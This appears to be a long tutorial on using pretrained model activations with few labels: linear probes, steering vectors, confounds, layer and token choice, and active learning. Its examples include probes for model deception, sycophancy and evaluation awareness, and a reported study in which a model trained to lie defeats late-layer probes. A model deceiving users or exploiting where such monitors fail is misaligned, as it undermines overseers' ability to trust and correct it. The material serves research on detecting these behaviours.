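# Reusing a Pretrained Model's Internal Features to Specify New Behaviour from Few Labels

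## What it means to specify behaviour with features a model already has

A pretrained neural network has weights already fitted to a large body of text or images. During that training, the network learns to compute many distinctions that were not explicit training targets, such as whether a film review is favourable or which patch of a photograph shows a bird's head. Reusing internal features means finding one of these distinctions with a small number of labelled examples and using it, for instance, to flag certain outputs or change how the model answers. The labels need to supply less information than in ordinary supervised training, because they only have to pick out something the network already computes.

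### Layers, activations and directions

A network processes its input in steps called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers it computes for a given input are its activations. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model with 40 layers and 5,120 activations per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. Probes for language models usually read from this total, and steering vectors are usually added to it.

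Looking at the activations one at a time is mostly unrewarding. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, a single unit often responds strongly to several concepts that have nothing to do with one another. Researchers therefore look for features, meaning properties of the input that a person can read from many activations together. (Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly: for them a feature must also affect what the model does.)

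The simplest way to read many activations together is along a direction. The 5,120 activations are the coordinates of a point in 5,120-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector w in that space. To measure how far the point for input x lies along w, we multiply each activation in h(x) by the matching entry of w and add the results, which gives w · h(x). One point can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, for which a model's activations might score high on directions for "tallness", "symmetry" and "peak".

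### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions. Its strong form covers every concept a network uses, while its weak form covers only some and is in practice taken to hold approximately. Many studies support the weak form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, refusal, sycophancy and many other concepts.

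There is good evidence against the strong form. In the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie on a circle, which no single direction captures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. Some researchers reply that such curves are weaker evidence than they seem. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a ring of months can appear when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) recovers curved arrangements of dates and colours from simple linear parts. Numbers are an intermediate case, because language models place them on a curve yet compare them along a straight direction. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) starts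 from this finding.

Someone who wants to reuse a feature can leave most of this dispute open. They only need one concept to lie near a direction in one model, at one layer, on the inputs at hand. Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is testable only in this local form, because any counterexample to the weak version can be dismissed as a feature outside its "some". Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on steering in *From Weights to Activations*, requiring only approximate structure that makes the effect of an intervention predictable.

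Whether a model has a direction for a concept can depend on how the person words the concept. In a survey, Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on the model's activations predicted whether a square held a black or a white stone with 62–75% accuracy. When they instead predicted whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%, because the network had encoded the board by player rather than by colour. Frequency in the training data seems to matter as well. The survey also cites Merullo and colleagues, who found linear structure for relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

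Lee and colleagues also distinguish between a feature being readable at some layer and later layers using it to compute the output. A classifier that reads the feature accurately is evidence only that the feature is readable. Showing that later layers use it requires intervening on the activations.

### The task and the methods

A person starts with a few labels and an intended concept, which is the distinction they want the model to use. They may want to detect the concept in new inputs, locate it in an image, make the model's behaviour show more or less of it, or reward it during further training.

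Suppose someone runs a question-answering model and wants to mark overconfident answers, meaning wrong answers that the model states with high confidence. They have labelled 20 answers from transcripts, ten overconfident and ten not. With those labels they could fit a detector for overconfidence, test whether some other output of the model depends on it, or try to reduce it. With images, the task could be to locate an object part, and the labels would be positions.

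| Method | What the person labels | What the method computes | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Examples with and without the concept | A weighted sum of the activations of a frozen model, with a threshold | Detecting the concept in new inputs |
| Concept activation vector (CAV) | Examples of the concept, set against other examples | The normal of a linear boundary between the two sets, and how the output responds to movement along it | Testing whether the model's output depends on the concept |
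| Steering vector | Two contrasting sets of examples | A vector to add to the activations, often the difference between the two average activations | Changing behaviour while the model runs |
| Part localization from filters | The position of a part, such as a head, in a few images | Which filters (units that look for one pattern everywhere in an image) respond at that part | Finding the part in new images |

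Training towards a concept needs no fifth method, since a probe's score can serve as the reward. A rival approach, which needs no access to activations, is to paste the labelled answers into the prompt. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) model examples in a prompt and steering vectors as two ways of raising the weight a model gives to a concept it already has. In their account, examples add evidence for the concept, while steering shifts its starting odds.

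### Why a few labels can be enough

The clearest evidence comes from images. In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) tested ResNet50, an image network trained on 1,000 categories, on 1,000 categories it had never seen, such as the coati and the numbat. For each pair of new categories, they averaged the network's activations over a few example images per category and assigned each test image to the category with the nearer average. This rule was right 98.6% of the time with five images per category and 92.0% with one. Applied to raw pixels or to the activations of an untrained network, it was right about 50–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten labels were enough because the features learned in pretraining already separated the new categories well.

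Their theory explains when this happens. The error rate equals the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds a signal-to-noise ratio, and for two concepts whose examples spread equally widely the main terms of that ratio are

SNR = ½ · S / √(1/(D·m) + Q/m + P)

Here m is the number of labelled examples per concept, S is the squared distance between the centres of the two concepts relative to the spread of their examples, and D is the number of dimensions over which that spread extends. P and Q measure how far examples vary along the line that joins the two centres, P for the concept under test and Q for the other one. If P and Q are negligible, the ratio becomes ½ · S · √(D·m). Few labels are then needed if pretraining has separated the concepts well and the remaining variation spreads over many dimensions, so that most of it does not lie along the line between the centres. Because P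 is not divided by m, averaging more examples does not remove the error when examples of the concept under test vary a great deal along that line.

Animals in photographs are similar to what ResNet50 had already learned, so overconfidence may be a harder case. Results on language models are encouraging but less striking. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes for spam and for dishonest answers on one to ten positive examples. With so few positives, adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are usually easy to collect, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average compared with training on equal numbers of each. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit almost disappeared.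 Larger models often needed fewer positive examples, though the trend was uneven.

More labels still improve accuracy. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.823 with 90 labelled examples and 0.927 with 900. Twenty labels should give our person a usable first detector if the model represents the concept well, but they are unlikely to give the best one.

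### Why a perfect fit proves little

With this few labels, the detector will almost certainly classify its own training examples perfectly, and that success carries almost no information. A layer in a language model commonly has 4,096 activations. With ten labelled answers, finding a weighted sum of those activations that equals +1 on every positive example and −1 on every negative one means solving ten equations in 4,096 unknown weights. If none of the ten activation vectors is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for any labels. Some linear rule therefore fits each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings perfectly, including labels chosen by coin toss. For any one labelling, the solutions form a family with 4,086 free dimensions.

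A linear rule can perfectly separate far more than ten examples. For random points with random labels, the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) derives from Cover's theorem that a linear rule can on average separate twice as many points as there are dimensions, or about 8,000 here. Real activations are harder to separate than random points, but perfect separation is normal for them too. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested six datasets at 28 layers each in a few-label setting and found the training examples perfectly separable in 152 of the 168 cases.

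Something other than the labels must therefore determine which of the fitting rules is learned. This depends partly on the fitting method and partly on the pretrained features. Many methods favour small weights, and the smallest weights that solve the ten equations always form a weighted sum of the ten activation vectors, because any part of w at right angles to all ten would lengthen w without changing the scores. The difference between two averages is also a weighted sum of these vectors. Small weights are enough to read a distinction that the network represents strongly, but a barely represented one needs large weights, so a method that favours small weights in effect favours whatever pretraining made prominent. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) similarly point out in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* that many settings of a whole network's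 weights fit the training data perfectly, but only some of them work on new data.

A rule that guesses at random would get ten new, balanced examples all right only about once in 1,024 tries. Someone therefore learns far more from testing a rule on ten held-out labels than from a perfect score on the ten used to fit it.

### Where the specification can go wrong

Errors can remain even after a good score on fresh examples, because the labels may fit several concepts, the fitted direction may mix concepts, or the model's own concept may be wrong.

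In an extreme case of labels that fit several concepts, Sahoo and colleagues took 250 problems from each of three question sets and labelled each problem deductive, inductive or abductive according to its set. A linear probe recovered the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy on held-out problems. But "deductive" and "came from LogiQA", one of the sets, were the same label throughout, including in the held-out problems, so no score could show which of the two the probe had found. The person with 20 answers runs the same risk on a smaller scale if, say, most of the overconfident ones concern history, or lack words like "perhaps". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the researchers checked for hedging words and found none in their data's answers before crediting a steering vector with capturing confidence.

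An overconfidence direction also mixes concepts, since overconfidence depends on both the confidence the model states and whether its answer is right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one probe to stated confidence and another to actual accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. A direction fitted to "overconfident or not" will blend the two in proportions that depend on which answers are in the sample. If the ten answers in the "not" group mostly state low confidence, the direction will largely detect stated confidence and will flag confident answers that are correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that the components that inflate stated confidence respond to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is correct, which makes that outcome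 more plausible. Fitting the two directions separately and comparing their scores would specify the concept better, though it needs labels for both.

Even with clean labels and a pure direction, the feature may not match the facts. Miao and Ungar's accuracy direction correlated with the model's real accuracy at r = 0.80, which is high but leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. If the model represents a false answer as sound, a detector built on that representation will miss the error. Tyagi and Heimersheim excluded such cases by keeping only the emails that the model classified correctly and the questions it answered correctly when not pressed to lie. This was reasonable because they wanted to detect dishonesty, not ignorance. Someone marking overconfident answers cannot exclude these cases, because the marking is meant to catch false answers that the model represents as sound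 and states with confidence.

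## Choosing the examples, the layer and the place to read

Before fitting anything, a person has to choose the examples to label, the layer to read and the tokens or image positions at which to read it. The examples matter most because a bad set can give a perfect score for the wrong concept, while a bad choice of layer usually shows up as a low score.

### Positives and negatives

The positives should differ from one another in as many ways as possible apart from the concept. If real positives are too rare for that, a language model can write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim tried this with spam, using GPT-4o-mini to write new emails modelled on one to ten real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average, roughly as much as doubling the number of real emails. Performance fell when the positives reached ten or twenty times their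 original number, probably because the probes began to detect the style of the generated emails, some of which were very alike. When nearly all the positives are synthetic and none of the negatives are, a probe can fit the labels almost as well by detecting GPT-4o-mini's writing as by detecting spam.

The choice of negatives determines what the probe must distinguish the concept from. With ten hesitant negatives, the rule "states high confidence" classifies all 20 examples correctly. If five of the ten are instead confident and correct, it gets only 15 right. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) applies the same idea to sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false claim. In 29% of its negatives, the model agrees with a user who is right, so a probe that has only learned to detect agreement misclassifies them. The choice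 of negatives also matters for image concepts, such as features of skin lesions.

Adding more negatives of the same kind helps less when the probe will be used on inputs that differ from the labelled ones. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their email probes on spam text messages, the large negative set raised AUROC by only 0.012 with one to ten positives, and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell slightly.

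### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two examples that differ only in the concept. Subtracting one example's activations from the other's cancels whatever they share. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio showed the model each of 306 true facts twice, as the start of a reply by an "honest" assistant and by a "deceptive" one. Only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) differed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents a task as a test, and the other presents it as an ordinary request.

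Pairs do not control for the wording that creates the contrast. The first set of pairs fits the description "the model was told to deceive in the system prompt" as well as it fits "the model intends to deceive". Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed this by instructing a model either to be honest or to deceive, then inserting replies that asserted nothing and so could not be lies. Probes still told the two instructions apart, with an AUROC of 0.66–0.95 on new episodes and new wordings.

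Our person could pair a wrong answer in confident wording with the same wrong answer in hesitant wording. These differ only in stated confidence, so they would also need pairs of equally confident answers, one right and one wrong.

### Crossing the concept with its confounds

Suppose all ten overconfident answers are long and all ten careful ones are short. The rules "overconfident" and "long" then both score 20 out of 20, so the labels give no reason to prefer either rule. Now suppose the person instead labels five long and five short answers of each kind. "Overconfident" still scores 20, but "long" correctly classifies only the five long overconfident answers and the five short careful ones, so it scores 10, no better than guessing.

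A little algebra shows what this does to a fitted direction. Assume that overconfidence adds a vector a to the activations and that length adds a vector b. If a share p of the positives and a share q of the negatives are long, the difference of means is

a + (p − q) · b

plus whatever else differs between the groups. In the first set of labels p − q = 1, and the direction is an equal blend of overconfidence and length. In the crossed set p − q = 0, and length drops out. With eight long answers among the positives and two among the negatives, the direction is a + 0.6b, and "long" scores 16 out of 20.

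The general rule is to cross the concept with each suspected confound, so that the confound is equally common among positives and negatives. Crossing the concept and all the confounds with one another soon requires many labelled examples, since three yes-or-no confounds and the concept make 16 combinations. Under the same assumption, a difference of means only requires balancing each confound separately, for example by making half of each group long and half of each group about history. The labels held back for testing need the same balance, because otherwise a probe that detects length instead of the concept will pass the test.

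Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, measured how much this can matter. Earlier work had fitted probes to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test, typically by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chat. But benchmark questions also have a rigid format, such as multiple choice. Devbunova therefore added other combinations of purpose and format, for instance by having a language model rewrite ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions, and fitted probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without them.

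| Prompts | Classed as a test by the probe fitted on benchmark questions and ordinary chat | Classed as a test by the probe fitted on all four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary request, conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe fitted on the usual contrast had learned the format. Devbunova had matched the lengths of the two original sets, so length does not explain the result, and rewriting ordinary requests in an academic tone did not make the probe class them as tests. The second column of results somewhat overstates how well the second probe works, because the held-out prompts were of the same four kinds as those used for fitting. All the conversational tests also came from one dataset, so the probe may partly recognise where prompts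 come from. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) builds on the result and adds further controls for the form of the prompt.

### When the correct answer and the model's answer share a label

Some confounds arise because labels are easier to get in some situations than in others. Someone who wants a lie detector will have many examples of a model answering honestly and few of it lying. In the honest examples, the same labels fit both "the correct answer" and "what the model will say".

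Jayabahu studied this in September 2026 with a game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite value. It replies with one of two letters whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, which separates the value it reports from the letter it produces. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals on every trial tested, then trained a probe at each layer to predict the true bit from the activations at the last token before the answer.

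On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer give identical labels, so fitting a probe to either produces the same probe. Labels from ally trials therefore don't determine which of the two the probe will follow on rival trials. There the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

In this model, whether a probe fitted on ally trials alone also worked on rival trials depended on the layer. Up to the middle layers, it ranked rival trials correctly by the true bit. It began to fail at around layers 24 to 26 of 42, and at the last layer its AUROC averaged 0.006 over three training runs, which means it ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there to the end, so the true bit could still be read at the last layer. Someone who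 tested only the ally-trained probe at that layer might wrongly conclude that training had taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it.

Adding more ally trials to the test set would not have exposed the problem. In a related experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes each classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

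Besides the separation of the labels, the mixed probes had about twice as many examples, and they had labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may lack. They may also have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, though no model lied reliably in that version.

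Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in more varied material. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted on one of five kinds of true and false statement, such as empirical or fictional ones, generally worked well on the other four. They nearly failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55, and did no better when the prompt asked for a dishonest speaker, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe fitted on all the kinds together scored high on every one, so a direction that covers them all exists, but fitting on narrower labels had not found it. The combined probe had labels from every kind of lie in the test, however, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds may evade even broadly trained detectors.

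### The layer

Nobody knows the best layer in advance, but the middle of the network is a sensible place to start. Ying and colleagues found that transfer between kinds of truth peaked at intermediate layers in all the models they tuned, and they chose layer 33 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) chose layer 31 of the same model by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the labels and scoring on the rest. A probe on the last layers is more likely to pick up what the model is about to say, because those layers feed its output directly. The best layer also depends on the intended use. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best one for detection.

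With 20 labels, comparing every layer is risky. If a probe is right 75% of the time, its score on 20 examples has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so the best of 40 layers may have scored highest by chance. Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed one layer per model and held back no positive examples for tuning, reasoning that someone with only a handful cannot spare any. A reasonable compromise is to try four or five layers spread over the middle of the network.

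The examples used to compare layers also matter. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) fitted 480 probes, one for each of six training sets at each of 80 layers, and kept the best from each training set by AUROC on a single dataset. Any confound in that dataset would influence the choice. Ying and colleagues used a stricter criterion, choosing the layer at which probes fitted on one kind of truth worked best on the other kinds. No choice of layer will correct for confounded labels, though. Devbunova's first probe misclassified over 94% of the reformatted requests at every layer reported, from 8 to 31.

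### The token or image position

Each token has its own activations, so a probe for a whole answer must reduce them to one score. Common options are to read only the last token, average over tokens, take the maximum, or learn a weight for each token (attention pooling). The last token's activations can draw on everything before it. An average is steadier but dilutes a signal that appears in only a few words, while a maximum keeps such a signal but is sensitive to outliers.

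The best option varies with the concept. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content in sentences, and the maximum for social and governance content. Bajwa and Poesio likewise found that the best option depended on the behaviour and the data. Taking the maximum can reintroduce length as a confound, because a longer answer has more tokens and so more chances of a high value. Attention pooling has extra weights to learn, and 20 labels may be too few to learn them well. For our person, the last token of the answer or an average over the answer is a safer start.

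Which tokens are left out also matters. In a standard language model, the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so activations at the question's tokens carry no information about the particular answer that followed. Bajwa and Poesio left out the system prompt in their deception data because it contains the words "honest" and "deceptive". For high-stakes requests, they also removed the formatting tokens that mark turns in a chat, which diluted the average because they were identical in both classes and made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. Formatting tokens also make "three tokens before the end" an unreliable instruction. Jayabahu notes that this position holds different kinds of token in Llama and Gemma because their chat formats differ.

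In a convolutional image network, a layer's activations form a grid, with one value per filter at each position. Averaging over the grid works for detecting whether an image contains a bird, but it discards the information needed to locate the bird's head. For that, the person has to keep the positions separate and label them.

### Spending the next label

After the first 20 labels, more labels drawn at random may add little. If 95% of answers are either long and overconfident or short and careful, 20 random answers will contain one exception on average, and only the exceptions can distinguish a rule based on overconfidence from one based on length.

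Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, use the term task ambiguity for cases where the labelled examples fit more than one task. If a classifier is trained only on red squares and blue circles, the task could be to sort by colour or by shape, and the label of one blue square would settle which. They used active learning, in which the model selects the examples a person should label next, and had it select those on which it was least confident. In one of their datasets, of land birds and water birds, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. The model selected mostly mismatched images, and random selection needed five times as many labels. On three other datasets, random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many. Active learning made no difference to networks without pretraining or made them worse. Tamkin and colleagues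 suggest that this is because bird type and background are much easier to separate linearly in a pretrained network's activations.

The earlier algebra suggests why low confidence can be a good guide to which answers to label, and when it fails. Suppose the probe uses the blended direction a + b, with a and b at right angles and the threshold halfway between the two groups of labelled answers. If both vectors are equally long, a long careful answer falls exactly on the threshold, and the person will be asked about it. If b is three times as long as a, the long overconfident answers score 10 (in units of a's squared length), the short careful ones score 0, and the threshold is 5. A long careful answer then scores 9, so the probe confidently misclassifies it and the person is never asked about it.

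A safer method is to fit several classifiers and have a person label the examples on which they disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trained classifiers to fit the same labels while making their predictions on unlabelled examples as statistically independent as possible. Rewarding disagreement alone could produce a classifier and its exact reverse, which both use the same feature. A person then labels the examples that divide the classifiers most, such as a cow in a desert when the labelled cows all stood on grass, and keeps the classifier that does best. When the confound matched the labels perfectly, four such labels gave better results than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. The method works only if one of the classifiers has learned the intended concept and the unlabelled pool contains examples that distinguish it from the others.

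Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) later made the criterion more precise in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, which studies how a language model should choose clarifying questions about an ambiguous request. If all the remaining interpretations are equally likely and the person answers correctly, the best yes-or-no question divides those interpretations in half. The same applies to labels. With eight candidate rules, an example that splits them four to four yields one bit of information, whichever label it receives, and three such examples can single out one rule. An example that splits them seven to one yields only 0.54 bits on average. Labellers make mistakes, so it is unwise to discard a rule because of a single label.

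Disagreement is less useful for choosing the first examples to label, because there are no fitted rules yet to compare. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) tested this stage with logistic regression on the frozen activations of language models, across ten text tasks. Grouping the unlabelled texts into clusters and labelling typical members of different clusters beat random choice most often for first batches of up to about 250–300 labels. The advantage was large for a task with 77 categories and marginal for one with two, which is closer to our person's case. For later batches, no method was best on every task. *DALL* (2026), a labelling system for text, selects for human review the examples on which its labelling rules disagree most and its model's confidence is lowest.

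Our person could fit probes at a few layers, with both ways of reading the answer, and add simple rules such as "long" and "about history". They would run all of these on unlabelled transcripts and label the answers on which the probes and rules are most evenly split. These would soon include long careful answers and short overconfident ones. Because this method deliberately selects unusual cases, they can't use the new labels to estimate how often the detector will err in ordinary use. They would need a separate random sample of answers for that.

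## Linear probes: reading a concept from activations

Fitting a linear probe takes little computation once a person has chosen the examples, the layer and the tokens. They run the model on each labelled answer, save one activation vector h per answer, and look for weights w and a threshold t such that w · h is above t for overconfident answers and below t for the rest.

### Three ways to fit the weights

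The simplest method is the difference of means. It averages the activations of the positive examples (μ₊) and of the negative ones (μ₋) and subtracts:

w = μ₊ − μ₋, with t = w · (μ₊ + μ₋) / 2

The threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages, so there is nothing to tune.

Under this rule, an activation gets a large weight whenever its two averages are far apart, even if it also varies widely within each group and is therefore an unreliable guide. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this:

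w = C⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

C is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much the activations vary around their group's average, individually and together. If they vary independently, multiplying by C⁻¹ divides each difference by that activation's variance. The threshold is again the score of the midpoint.

Logistic regression has no closed formula. A computer adjusts w and an offset b step by step to minimise

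average of log(1 + exp(−y · s)) + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

where s = w · h + b is an example's score and y is +1 for positives and −1 for negatives. The threshold is at s = 0. The logarithm is 0.05 for an example that scores 3 on the correct side, 0.69 for one exactly on the threshold, and 3.05 for one that scores 3 on the wrong side.

The last term is a ridge penalty, which increases with the size of the weights. Fits with few labels need it because, as *RAPTOR* notes, a linear rule can often separate labelled activations almost perfectly when there are few labels and many activations. If some w and b separate the examples perfectly, doubling both always lowers the average loss, so without a penalty the weights grow without limit.

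The strength of the penalty, λ, also affects which direction logistic regression finds. With equal groups and a very large λ, w approaches (μ₊ − μ₋)/(4λ), a scaled-down difference of means. With no penalty, unlimited labels and normally distributed groups that share one covariance, logistic regression finds the same direction as discriminant analysis, as Marks and Tegmark prove in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). On the balanced, well-separated tasks in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026), swapping one direction for the other hardly changed the results.

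### An example with two features

Suppose each answer's activations consist of two numbers, one for overconfidence and one for length. The overconfident answers average (2, 3) and the careful ones average (0, 0). Within each group, overconfidence has a variance of 1, length has a variance of 4, and the two vary independently.

The difference of means is (2, 3), and its threshold is 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5. Discriminant analysis divides by the variances, which gives (2/1, 3/4) = (2, 0.75) and a threshold of 3.125. The two rules disagree about the unusual answers:

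| Answer | Score by difference of means (threshold 6.5) | Score by discriminant analysis (threshold 3.125) |
|---|---|---|
| Short and overconfident, at (2, 0) | 4, missed | 4, flagged |
| Long and careful, at (0, 3) | 9, wrongly flagged | 2.25, passed |

If both groups are normally distributed and equally common, the difference of means misclassifies about 15% of examples and discriminant analysis about 11%.

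Discriminant analysis gives length a small weight here only because length varies so much within each group. The method has no information about which feature the person had in mind. If the variance of length were 0.25, nearly all the overconfident answers would be long and nearly all the careful ones short, so discriminant analysis would produce the weights (2, 12) and get both unusual answers wrong. Whichever fitting method the person uses, they still need to label long and short examples of both overconfident and careful answers.

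A direction that classifies well can also differ from the direction along which the model represents the concept. Marks and Tegmark give the case of two features that are not at right angles. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature, which varies a great deal, lies along (0.6, 0.8). If the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements, the difference of means recovers (1, 0). The best direction for classifying is close to (0.64, −0.48), because this is at right angles to the unrelated feature, so projections onto it are unaffected by that feature. This direction is 37 degrees away from truth.

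Marks and Tegmark found signs of this in LLaMA-2-13B when they shifted activations along each fitted direction to make the model label false statements as true. On a scale where 1 is complete success, the difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33, although the two probes classified the statements about equally well. In the 70B model the scores were closer, at 0.81 and 0.61. These results are a reason to prefer the difference of means for steering, even if another probe detects the concept slightly better.

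### Which method suits few labels

Discriminant analysis is the least suited to few labels because it has to estimate the covariance matrix C. For 4,096 activations, C has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Twenty answers give only 18 independent vectors after subtracting each group's average, so the estimated C has no inverse and the formula can't be used without modification.

Having more labels than activations is not enough either. *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* cites Bickel and Levina's proof that the error rate of linear discriminant analysis approaches that of guessing as the ratio of activations to examples grows.

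The loss persists even when labelled examples outnumber activations. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) shows that estimating C multiplies the separation between the groups by √(1 − y), where y is the number of activations divided by the number of labelled examples. With 4,096 activations and about 5,500 examples, that factor is about one half, which raises an error rate of 11% to about 27%.

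With 20 labels, the method would work poorly even if C were known exactly. Multiplying by C⁻¹ makes all 4,096 directions count equally, so the small sampling errors in the two averages add up across all of them. With normally distributed activations and ten answers per group, the method would be wrong about 46% of the time on a concept where the ideal rule is wrong 11% of the time.

The usual remedies simplify C. *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) replaces it with a blend of the estimated matrix and its diagonal, which makes it invertible. A more drastic option is to ignore the correlations and keep only the variances, which *Sequential Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions Using Individual Discriminant Functions* (2022) describes as a simple remedy. This is close to naive Bayes, a classifier that treats the activations as independent of one another. *Revisiting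 Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the number of examples naive Bayes needs to approach its best error rate grows with the logarithm of the number of activations, whereas for logistic regression it grows in proportion to the number of activations. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 activations multiplies the number of examples needed by 1.2 for naive Bayes and by 4 for logistic regression. Logistic regression is usually more accurate once labels are plentiful.

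The person can get much of this benefit by dividing each activation by its overall standard deviation before taking the difference of means. In the two-feature example, this gives weights of (1, 0.48) and a threshold of 1.72, which classify both unusual answers correctly. The person can estimate the standard deviations from unlabelled answers. In a real model, this is only a partial correction because a feature such as length is spread over many activations.

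*RAPTOR* also standardises the activations, then fits ridge-penalised logistic regression with several values of λ. It keeps the λ that gives the highest accuracy on separate validation examples and refits on all the examples except the test set. Across six language models and six datasets, the probe's accuracy at the best layer was 86.6%, about 3 percentage points higher than with a fixed penalty and 4 higher than with the difference of means. Part of the gap with the difference of means may come from standardising, which that probe did not use.

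The difference of means was the most stable method. When the researchers repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the examples and refitted, its direction changed least on average, followed by RAPTOR's and then the direction fitted with a fixed penalty. It also did well on unfamiliar wording in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). When probes were fitted on textbook-style medical questions and tested on other styles, the two methods did about equally well in most styles, but the difference of means scored 0.070 AUROC higher in one.

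RAPTOR reserves 16% of the examples for choosing λ. With 20 labels, that leaves about three examples, too few to choose λ reliably. The difference of means on standardised activations is therefore a better starting point, and tuned logistic regression becomes worthwhile with perhaps a few hundred labels. If one class is much rarer than the other, logistic regression also needs weighted examples. With ten positives and 1,000 negatives, each positive should count 100 times as much as a negative. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that weighting worked better than sampling the rare class more often.

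The midpoint is the right threshold only if both kinds of answer are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious. In the two-feature example, if only 5% of answers in use are overconfident, the discriminant threshold with the fewest errors rises from 3.1 to 6.1. The short overconfident answer, which scores 4, would then go unflagged. A practical alternative is to score a few thousand unlabelled answers and set the threshold so that it flags as many as someone has time to check.

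### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

Another way to work with few labels is to give the probe better inputs. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels, that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. A probe that combines 16 meaningful features should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the sample than one with thousands of weights.

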